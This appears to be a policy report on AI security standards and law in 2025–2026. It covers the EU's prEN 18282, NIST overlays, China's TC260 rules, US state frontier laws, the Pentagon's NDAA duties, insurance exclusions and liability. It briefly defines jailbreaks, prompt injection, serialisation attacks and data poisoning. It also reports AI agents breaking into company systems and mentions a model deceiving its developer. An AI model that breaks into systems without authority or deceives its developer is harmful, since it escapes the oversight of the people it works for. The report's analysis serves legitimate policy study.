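The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the final text of the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal. The deadline was April 2025, according to slides from the Council of the EU, so the drafters had about nine months with the final law. A new request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk duties were then due to begin. prEN 18282 was due to go to public enquiry in August 2025 but went on 7 May 2026.

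ETSI had an easier job than JTC 21. It started from a finished British text, had no statute to match clause by clause and could leave "proportionate" undefined. JTC 21 had to write a standard that could later help determine whether a company had broken the law, and it needed consensus among a wide group of participants. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this group as the widest in the history of European AI standardisation.

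In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts, and they allowed publication without the usual final vote if the enquiry result was positive. They had already postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025).

When a standard skips the final vote, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, so the first version could still contain flaws that reviewers have already found. This is a concern for a security standard because attackers can read it too. Without any standard, though, each vendor would have to guess what to do.

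An organisation writing a report on AI standardisation also questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21, and on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Cost can also be an obstacle. The German standards body, DIN (2026), charges at least €149.80 for a copy of the draft, whereas EN 304 223 is free to download.

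### Where it stands, and what citation would change

The enquiry on prEN 18282 closed in mid-July 2026. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a list from Luxembourg, still showed the standard as under development that September. CEN plans to publish it on 12 January 2027.

EN 18286, a related standard on quality management, gives an idea of how long prEN 18282 might take. It was the first standard that CEN and CENELEC published for the AI Act. Its enquiry began on 30 October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The process took 349 days from enquiry to citation. At the same speed, prEN 18282 would reach the Official Journal around 21 April 2027, a little over seven months before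 Article 15 applies to hiring software and other listed uses.

This estimate rests on only one case and is probably optimistic. Quality management is an old discipline, and it is easier to agree on whether a company has a procedure for handling complaints than on how many planted instructions a model may follow. The Commission could also find that the text doesn't match the law and decline to cite it. But even with a six-month delay, the standard would be in place before the duties begin.

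Publication alone would have little legal effect. CEN and CENELEC could in theory adopt standards that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong", as Adam Leon Smith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*. The Commission's review before citation guards against that. Until a standard is cited, a vendor can offer compliance with it as evidence of good practice, but an authority may remain unconvinced.

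After the standard is cited, the burden of proof shifts to the authority, which has to show that the vendor's system does not comply, either because the vendor didn't actually follow the standard or because the system breaks the law anyway. A vendor with 60 staff could benefit more from this shift than from any particular technical advice in the standard.

The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes* states that the presumption of conformity extends only to the legal requirements a standard covers. An annex to prEN 18282 will match the standard's clauses to parts of Article 15. Following EN 18286 doesn't help a vendor comply with Article 15, because that standard supports the separate duty to have a quality management system. prEN 18282 leaves out ordinary cybersecurity, so a vendor would be unwise to rely on it alone to protect its servers.

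### NIST's overlays and Cyber AI Profile

In the United States, NIST is adapting two of its cybersecurity documents to AI. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls, and the Cybersecurity Framework is a shorter list of results that a security programme should achieve.

In August 2025, a NIST concept paper proposed five "control overlays" for AI, covering generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. An overlay selects security controls from NIST's catalogue for a particular kind of system and explains how to apply them. In January 2026, NIST released an outline of the predictive AI overlay for discussion.

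The bank's chatbot would come under the overlay for generative AI assistants. The catalogue's existing least privilege control limits users and programs to the access they need for their tasks. The overlay could explain that for a chatbot this includes the documents it can search and the tools it can call. The duty would resemble ETSI's, but auditors would already know the control number and have a long-established method for checking it.

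The Cyber AI Profile came out as a preliminary draft in December 2025, with comments open until the end of January 2026. It suggests a priority for each of the Cybersecurity Framework's 106 outcomes in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first is AI security in the sense used here. The profile helps a company decide what to do first but doesn't set minimum requirements.

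The overlays and the profile can become mandatory in different ways. Federal law already requires US agencies to protect most of their information systems with controls from SP 800-53, so an agency can add an overlay to its security plan without a new statute, then extend it to suppliers through contracts. A private bank could ignore both unless a regulator, customer or insurer required them. In early 2026 neither was final, so a buyer who wrote them into a contract would have been citing a draft.

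### China's route to a national standard

China issued a binding rule first and added the technical detail later. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures, effective 15 August, for generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must go through a security assessment and register with the authorities.

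The Chinese word *anquan* means both security and safety, and in these rules it also covers what a model tells its users, so most of a "security assessment" is not about hacking. For instance, the measures prohibit content that endangers national security or incites the overthrow of the socialist system. They also hold providers legally responsible as producers of online content.

The measures didn't say how to carry out an assessment. On 29 February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a technical document, TC260-003, that did. Its appendix lists 31 risks, which don't include theft of model weights. Seventeen concern discrimination or prohibited political and other harmful content, and the rest are mostly commercial wrongs, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers.

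TC260-003 does include some provisions on AI security in the narrower sense. Providers should separate the computers used for training from those that serve customers, watch for malicious inputs, audit their code and keep backups. These provisions are short and general, while the rules on content set numerical minimums. A provider must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. It must also ask the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

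Such thresholds are much easier to check than "proportionate protections", but they do little against a deliberate attack. If an attacker poisoned one record in 100,000, the share that Vassilev of NIST considered sufficient, a random sample of 4,000 would have only about a 4 per cent chance of including a bad record. A sample that did include one would still pass, because the threshold allows up to 160 unacceptable items.

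In April 2025 China turned the technical document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, so companies may in principle decline to follow it, while standards marked "GB" alone are mandatory. China also has a mandatory standard for AI, GB 45438-2025, in force since 1 September 2025, but it covers the labelling of AI-generated content, not the protection of systems.

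The interim measures and the labelling standard therefore bind providers directly, while GB/T 45654-2025 is only recommended. In practice, a provider that needs to register can hardly avoid GB/T 45654-2025, because the standard's predecessor was written as the basis for the assessment that registration requires. A provider could try to show that its service is safe in some other way, but an official would then have to approve a service that hadn't been assessed in the usual way. Providers that break the measures can face warnings, orders to correct the problem or suspension of the service, as well as penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

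## US state laws and Pentagon purchasing rules, 2025 to 2026

The United States has no general federal law on AI security, but three states have imposed binding duties on frontier developers, and Congress has told the Pentagon to set security conditions for its AI suppliers. The Commerce Department tried to use export controls for a similar purpose in January 2025 but gave up after four months.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

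The Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule mainly limited how many advanced AI chips companies could sell to each country. It also required any company that wanted standing permission to fill large data centres abroad with these chips to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting. These standards included FedRAMP High, a list of more than 400 controls that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud services. The rule also put model weights under export control for the first time, covering closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

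Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Critics had objected mostly to the limits on chip sales, but dropping the rule also removed its security conditions. The new administration dropped the rule, as it had Biden's executive order, more easily than it could have undone a statute.

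### Three states, one clause on model weights

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, and the state substantially amended it in early 2026. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The table draws on the legal text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and a comparison of all three laws in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

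| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must meet the clause on weights | Developers of a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Duty on model weights | Publish a framework that describes how the company secures unreleased weights | Same | Same |
| Does the law name a measure? | No, but the company must follow its own framework | Same | Same |
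| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration, 1 January 2028 for the framework |

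A bank or shop that pays to use another company's model has no duties under these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms this for New York, even for companies that build their own applications on such a model.

Securing model weights is one of ten topics that a developer's framework must cover. The developer must describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amended New York law uses the same language as California's. None of the three laws sets a minimum level of security. A California State Assembly analysis from July 2025 noted that SB 53 did not prescribe particular standards for developers' plans.

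Under these laws, a company can also be fined for breaking its own framework, so a developer that promises multi-factor login there must use it. This gives companies a reason to be vague. Suppose one developer writes that at most 40 employees can access its weights and that it checks the list every month, while another writes only that it follows industry best practice. The first breaks the law if it skips a month, but the second could skip every check for a year and still have a decent defence.

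Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates SB 53's treatment of security as partial. One reason is that the law doesn't specify which attackers a company should prepare for. The European Commission's code is stronger on this point because it requires signatories to name those attackers.

The phrase "unreleased model weights" is also ambiguous, and neither California nor Illinois defines it. It probably includes the weights of a model that customers can use online but cannot download, because the company has not released the weights themselves. A company could claim, however, that the phrase covers only models not yet on the market.

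From January 2028, the Illinois act requires a framework that covers safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. Some readings overstate this duty. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, for example, states that the act requires the safeguards themselves, from January 2027.

### Thefts and fines

The California and Illinois laws do not necessarily require a developer to report the theft of its weights. Unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If foreign spies copied a frontier model and used it for research, this provision would not require the developer to report the theft. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours.

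California's legislators narrowed SB 53 with late changes that limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. New York also narrowed its law. The version that reached the governor's desk in 2025 required third-party audits and allowed penalties of up to $30 million, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. That version also prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

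The remaining fines are small for the companies concerned and would mostly hurt their reputations. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million, the minimum for the "large" category. The EU's maximum fine for breaching Article 55 would be at least 15 times as large.

Under the California and Illinois laws, smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish some information about new models. They face no such fine, however, because the main penalty clause in each law mentions only large frontier developers. These duties are therefore closer to advice for a well-funded start-up with a powerful model and little revenue.

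Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside check. Each year a large developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the company. The auditor can see the unredacted framework and other necessary materials, though the developer may require the auditor to view them on its premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

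This is a real improvement on the voluntary commitments, but the act sets no minimum for security. The auditor assesses compliance with the act, which includes following the developer's own framework, so a company that accurately describes weak protection could pass. The audit would work much better alongside a requirement to reach a stated security level.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but most of the official evidence about it is still to come. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of reported incidents, and the attorney general must produce summaries of whistleblower reports. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case under the law yet.

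The clearest lesson of the first year is that the legal definition of an incident can leave out serious break-ins. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. The law's definitions help explain why. Unless a model deceives its own developer, an incident has to involve death or injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in that exposes another company's data normally falls far short of that. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 1047 and SB 53, called the gap a mistake.

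*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, is more positive. It describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before writing stricter rules, with companies designing and disclosing their own protections and the state checking their claims. The report calls the law a critical first step but concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the group that first proposed this approach to the governor, so the report's criticism carries more weight than its support for the basic design.

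In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards for AI developers and require independent testing throughout a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. The agency made them less than eleven months after SB 53 took effect, under the same governor who had vetoed a stricter bill.

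### California's laws on evaluators and auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent AI testers on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a system for approving "independent verification organisations", which assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

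Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires developers to undergo an assessment. A California State Senate release describes SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as a voluntary framework. AB 1405 regulates auditors. The state must set up a register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). These audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

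The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills and called for mandatory national requirements. The association's concern about timing is reasonable, because auditors assessing a company's security today have few agreed tests to apply. But somebody has to develop them, and approved organisations with paying clients could do much of that work.

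The states' deadlines are also poorly aligned. Illinois requires its first audits in 2028, a year before California must have its register in place. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors often lack AI safety expertise and AI safety researchers often lack formal audit experience. Newsom has ordered agencies to fast-track both California laws, which could help.

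### What Congress asked of the Pentagon

Congress's annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has two sections on AI security. Section 1512 covers the Pentagon's own AI systems, and section 1513 covers the companies that supply them.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (AGORA, 2025) required the Pentagon to develop and implement a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must address attacks including prompt injection, model extraction, tampering, data leaks and attacks through suppliers. It must also address jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and model serialisation attacks, in which someone hides malicious code in a model file so that it runs when a computer loads the file. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

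Section 1513 could matter much more to developers. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the order to write a security framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires. The framework has to cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data. It applies to the AI system and its components, including source code, model weights, training data and details of its development methods, while the clause in the state laws mentions only weights.

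Protection must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could cause. The top tier, for the most capable systems, must protect them similarly to national security systems, the government computers used for intelligence, military command and classified information. This is far more demanding than anything in the state laws.

A supplier may struggle to confine such protection to its work for the Pentagon. If it sells the military the same model it sells everyone else, a thief can steal the weights from its commercial servers, so strict rules for the military copy would achieve little unless the company protected every copy equally well. The company might resist having to do so, because Section 1513 tells the Pentagon to tailor its requirements narrowly. Even so, Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) predicts that the requirements may become de facto standards outside the defence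 sector.

Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefits of reducing security risks. If keeping a model on an isolated network delayed each update by a week, the delay might be justified for a model that helps to plan operations but not for one that sorts orders for spare parts. The statute doesn't define how much delay is too much, so the result depends on officials' judgment. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite a January 2026 memo by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that included the line "speed wins". They suggest that Congress may have to press the Pentagon to take the security benefits seriously.

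### From the framework to a contract

Under Section 1513, the Pentagon must first write the framework, in consultation with industry and academia, and then amend its purchasing rules (DFARS) or take similar action. Only after that would companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon have to follow the framework as a condition of their contracts.

Congress wanted the Pentagon to build on existing schemes as far as feasible, including the CMMC certification programme and NIST's SP 800 series, for which NIST is already writing AI overlays. An AI supplier might therefore need a CMMC certificate with additional AI requirements, or it could lose the contract.

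The framework has no deadline. Crowell & Moring trace CMMC to a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019. The certification rule began to bind contractors nearly six years later, in November 2025. If the AI requirements took as long, they would reach contracts in late 2031. They will probably arrive sooner, because the Pentagon can extend the certification system it now has.

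Congress required the Pentagon to send its committees an update on Section 1513 by 16 June 2026, the same day the Section 1512 policy was due, and a report on the Pentagon's AI security practices by 31 August. In July, Basumallik and colleagues still described the framework as forthcoming and did not say whether the Pentagon had sent the June update. The act does not require the Pentagon to publish either document, so a lack of public news would not prove that the Pentagon missed the deadlines, but it does leave suppliers unsure what they will have to do.

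Another part of the fiscal 2026 act may produce requirements sooner. Section 1533 gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, including their security, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, which could exclude a powerful model used by a small unit. The act also requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), but the guidance will not be binding.

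Congress had not finished the fiscal 2027 act by early December 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found that the House and Senate drafts included provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. Such reports could inform the framework's requirements by showing which attacks actually happen.

### Liability for false statements

A supplier that lies about meeting a security requirement in a federal contract risks much more than losing the contract. The False Claims Act, a Civil War law, makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government or uses a false statement to get one paid. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't avoid liability by deliberately not checking, but it doesn't include honest mistakes. The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could influence the government's decision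 to pay.

Suppose a supplier hosts a model for the Pentagon and certifies that only vetted staff can access the weights. A manager knows that an unvetted contractor has had access for a year, and the supplier has sent twelve monthly invoices in that time. A court finds that the lapse made the service worth $500,000 less than the government paid. The supplier would owe three times that loss, or $1.5 million, plus a penalty of $14,308 to $28,619 for each false claim, at 2025 rates. For twelve invoices, the penalties would total about $172,000 to $343,000.

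Someone who works for the supplier could bring the case, even if the government has never inspected the supplier's servers. A private person who sues on the government's behalf normally receives 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. The case against Aerojet Rocketdyne began this way. In *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), Freshfields reports a steady run of cybersecurity settlements during 2025 and expects AI security requirements to become a prime target too.

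Liability for false statements will be strongest where the Pentagon's framework names specific measures, because those statements will be easier to prove false. The fiscal 2026 act bans the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, subject to waivers, and Freshfields expects suppliers to have to certify that they don't use it in defence work. An investigator could check that certification against the supplier's software. A promise of "proportional" security leaves much more room for honest disagreement, and a supplier that made a defensible judgement probably did not lie.

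Until that framework is written into contracts, a supplier can be liable only for false statements about requirements that already apply. For example, if a company stores sensitive military data on the servers that run its AI model, existing DFARS clauses may require it to protect those servers.

### The executive order against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. According to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, the order's main argument is that states will create 50 different regimes, which will hinder innovation, particularly by start-ups.

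This argument is weak when applied to the clause on model weights. California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds and nearly the same words. Latham & Watkins expects a developer that already complies in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin. The clause applies only above $500 million in revenue, so most start-ups are exempt. The laws differ in their audits and reporting deadlines, but a company can comply with all three sets of deadlines by meeting the shortest.

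An executive order can't repeal a state law. According to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), that takes an act of Congress or a successful court case, and two attempts to pass a federal law overriding state AI rules had already failed. The White House published a framework for such a law in March 2026 and cited the RAISE Act as an example of the problem the law would address.

The order has not stopped states from passing AI laws so far. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within two weeks of it, and Illinois and California passed their new laws the following summer. The order may have encouraged New York to copy California's wording, since matching laws are easier to defend against complaints about a patchwork of state rules. But developers had also asked for consistent rules, so it is hard to separate the order's influence from theirs.

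These laws may matter well beyond the states that passed them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

Congress could still override the states. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft would block for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, though no one has formally introduced it. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress overrode the state laws without adding a security clause, frontier developers would lose their only general duty under US law to explain how they protect their model weights.

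## Pressure from insurers, customers and courts, 2024 to 2026

A company can face consequences for weak AI security even where no statute requires it to protect its AI systems. An insurer can refuse cover, a customer can buy elsewhere, and a court can order the company to compensate people harmed by its carelessness. Insurers have changed the most since 2024, but so far they have mostly declined to cover AI risks instead of demanding better protection.

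### AI exclusions

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when ordinary policies covered hacking losses that insurers had never priced. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

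An insurer usually makes such a change with an endorsement, a clause that alters a standard policy. Many American endorsements come from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026 Verisk has offered an optional endorsement, CG 40 47, for general liability policies, which cover injury and damage that a business causes to others. It removes cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI. Verisk's definition covers any trained model "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That includes every chatbot, but an insurer and its customer could disagree about whether it includes a fraud model that only scores payments.

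The insurer W.R. Berkley went further and proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Under that wording, if a client sued a law firm over a leaked file and wrongly alleged that an AI assistant had leaked it, the allegation could be enough for Berkley to refuse the firm's claim. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkley has introduced absolute AI exclusions in three types of policy, including those that protect company directors and cover professional mistakes.

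The technology news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI. Approval does not require an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG said it had no current plans to do so after obtaining approval. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* describes the exclusions as relatively easy to avoid because they are not yet standard. That may change, since a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) sees more and more insurers filing to use Verisk's endorsements.

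Insurance has less influence over AI security than CSIS, a Washington think tank, suggests when it calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States. Excluding AI from general liability policies changes little for security, because those policies pay for harm to other people and would not normally have compensated a developer for the theft of its own weights. Standalone cyber policies matter more, and they still generally cover privacy and security breaches involving AI. This coverage is an exception in a table CSIS reproduces from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, which marks as excluded 90 of the 112 combinations of 14 AI risks and eight types of corporate policy.

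Cover for AI agents is less certain. On 10 July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for them. Existing cyber policies may also have a gap, because cover under some of them depends on how they define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, a company whose own agent enters systems without authority may not be covered. Insurers have therefore started to make customers pay for the consequences of poor containment, without telling them what good containment would be.

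### Conditions and new AI policies

An insurer can improve security if it offers cover on condition that the customer takes certain precautions. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, argues for this approach over exclusion. A few insurers have begun to try it. Beazley's underwriters ask set questions about how a customer manages AI before they offer cover, and Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool itself before insuring the tool's performance. CSIS describes several other products:

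| Insurer | What it covers | Limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, since 2018 | A model that misses an agreed accuracy or error rate | Insurer and customer must agree on the target first |
| AXA XL, since October 2024 | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |
| Testudo, since January 2026 | Lawsuits over generative AI | Medium-sized and large companies |
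| Armilla | Poor performance, false answers, regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer |

In this table, only AXA XL's policy names an attack on an AI system. The others mainly cover models that give wrong answers or perform badly, so they give a company more reason to test accuracy than to protect its model weights. Few companies have bought any of these policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to underwriters, says that most companies have no AI-specific policy and that many have lost AI cover without noticing (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). She has an interest in that conclusion, but her claim that most companies have no AI-specific policy is consistent with the small size of the market.

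The main obstacle is that insurers can't see what their customers do. A developer can say that only 40 people have access to its weights, and the underwriter has no practical way to check. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, the organisers noted that most answers were based on opinion instead of data, and that underwriters collected little information about customers' use of AI. An insurer that can't tell careful companies from careless ones has to charge both the same, so careful companies get no discount.

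Cyber insurance had the same problem for two decades. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study that it had largely failed as a private regulator. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. The CSIS paper contradicts itself on this point, first crediting cyber underwriters with deciding what corporate security looked like in practice and later accepting Schwarcz and Wolff's findings. The later passage is better supported. Insurers probably did spread a few basic controls, such as multi-factor login, that an applicant can easily confirm on a form.

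Insurers have even less influence over frontier developers, who can't buy nearly enough cover for their risks. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while claimants were seeking billions. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 share filing that a severe AI incident might exceed the capacity of one insurer or even the whole industry, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing also disclosed rising costs of cover for directors and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully pay for.

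Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. A captive makes financial sense, but it would be a poor check on security because it is unlikely to refuse cover to its owner.

### Questionnaires and certificates

Large customers often check a supplier's security before they sign a contract. They send a questionnaire, which for an AI supplier might cover who can read the customer's prompts, whether engineers need a second factor to log in, and which files an assistant can open. If the answers become part of the contract, the customer can sue over a false one. But in the British government's 2025 survey of cyber security breaches, only about 14 per cent of businesses said they reviewed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers. Large firms did so far more often, so the pressure falls mostly on suppliers who sell to them.

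A certificate saves a supplier from proving the same things to every customer. The best-known one for AI is for meeting ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. To get it, a company must give named people responsibility for AI, assess the AI's risks and effects, keep records and audit itself. An outside certifier then checks that it does. Amazon's cloud business announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025.

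ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard and sets no minimum level of security. Two certified companies could protect their model weights very differently, provided that each had assessed the risk and followed its own procedures. The older ISO/IEC 27001 deals with information security more directly but was not written for AI. Reliable figures on the adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 certification are scarce. Most published figures come from companies that sell audits or compliance software, which benefit if certification looks unavoidable.

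AIUC has also written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and offers insurance to companies that pass an audit against it. This has an advantage over an ordinary certificate, because AIUC loses money if it insures companies with bad security. But AIUC also gains customers by certifying companies, and its possible losses are modest, at up to $50 million per company.

Customers have much less power over the few companies that sell frontier models. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Under those terms, a bank that pays $2 million a year could recover at most $2 million if a security failure at OpenAI cost it $30 million. According to CSIS, other developers offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. Large customers report accepting terms from these developers that they would refuse from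 any other supplier, because they would otherwise have to do without a frontier model.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

An incident in October 2026 gives some idea of whether customers punish weak security. On 26 October, Cathedral, a security start-up only a few months old, disclosed that its AI agents had entered some of Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, including some about Anthropic's advanced models.

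Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It also said it had found no evidence of anyone else exploiting the same flaws, according to the Peruvian outlet Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026).

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Each company has a motive to slant its account. Cathedral is new and looking for customers, and Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it needs to sell shares to the public, on the day Cathedral published its findings.

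No commercial effect of the intrusion had become public by early December. News reports don't mention any customer who left, and Anthropic had not yet published results for that quarter. This is only weak evidence that buyers don't care, because the agents did not reach customers' conversations with the model, which most customers would worry about most. Companies with annual contracts also could not easily have left within six weeks.

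Customers may also find it hard to leave later. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investor analysis written before the intrusion, says that Anthropic's coding tool has 54 per cent of the business market for such tools, and that customers have built it so deeply into their software development that they wouldn't easily replace it. Such a customer will probably send Anthropic a longer questionnaire but still renew the contract.

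The incident also shows a limit of certificates. Anthropic had held one for managing AI, but the agents got in through outside suppliers' software that was unrelated to its models. A buyer assessing a developer's security has to ask about its personnel and sales systems too.

### How a voluntary framework becomes reasonable care

In most American negligence cases, a company is liable if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure harmed someone. Judges and juries decide afterward what was reasonable. They often look at what similar companies do, but a 1932 case about two tugboats established that a company can't rely on common practice alone.

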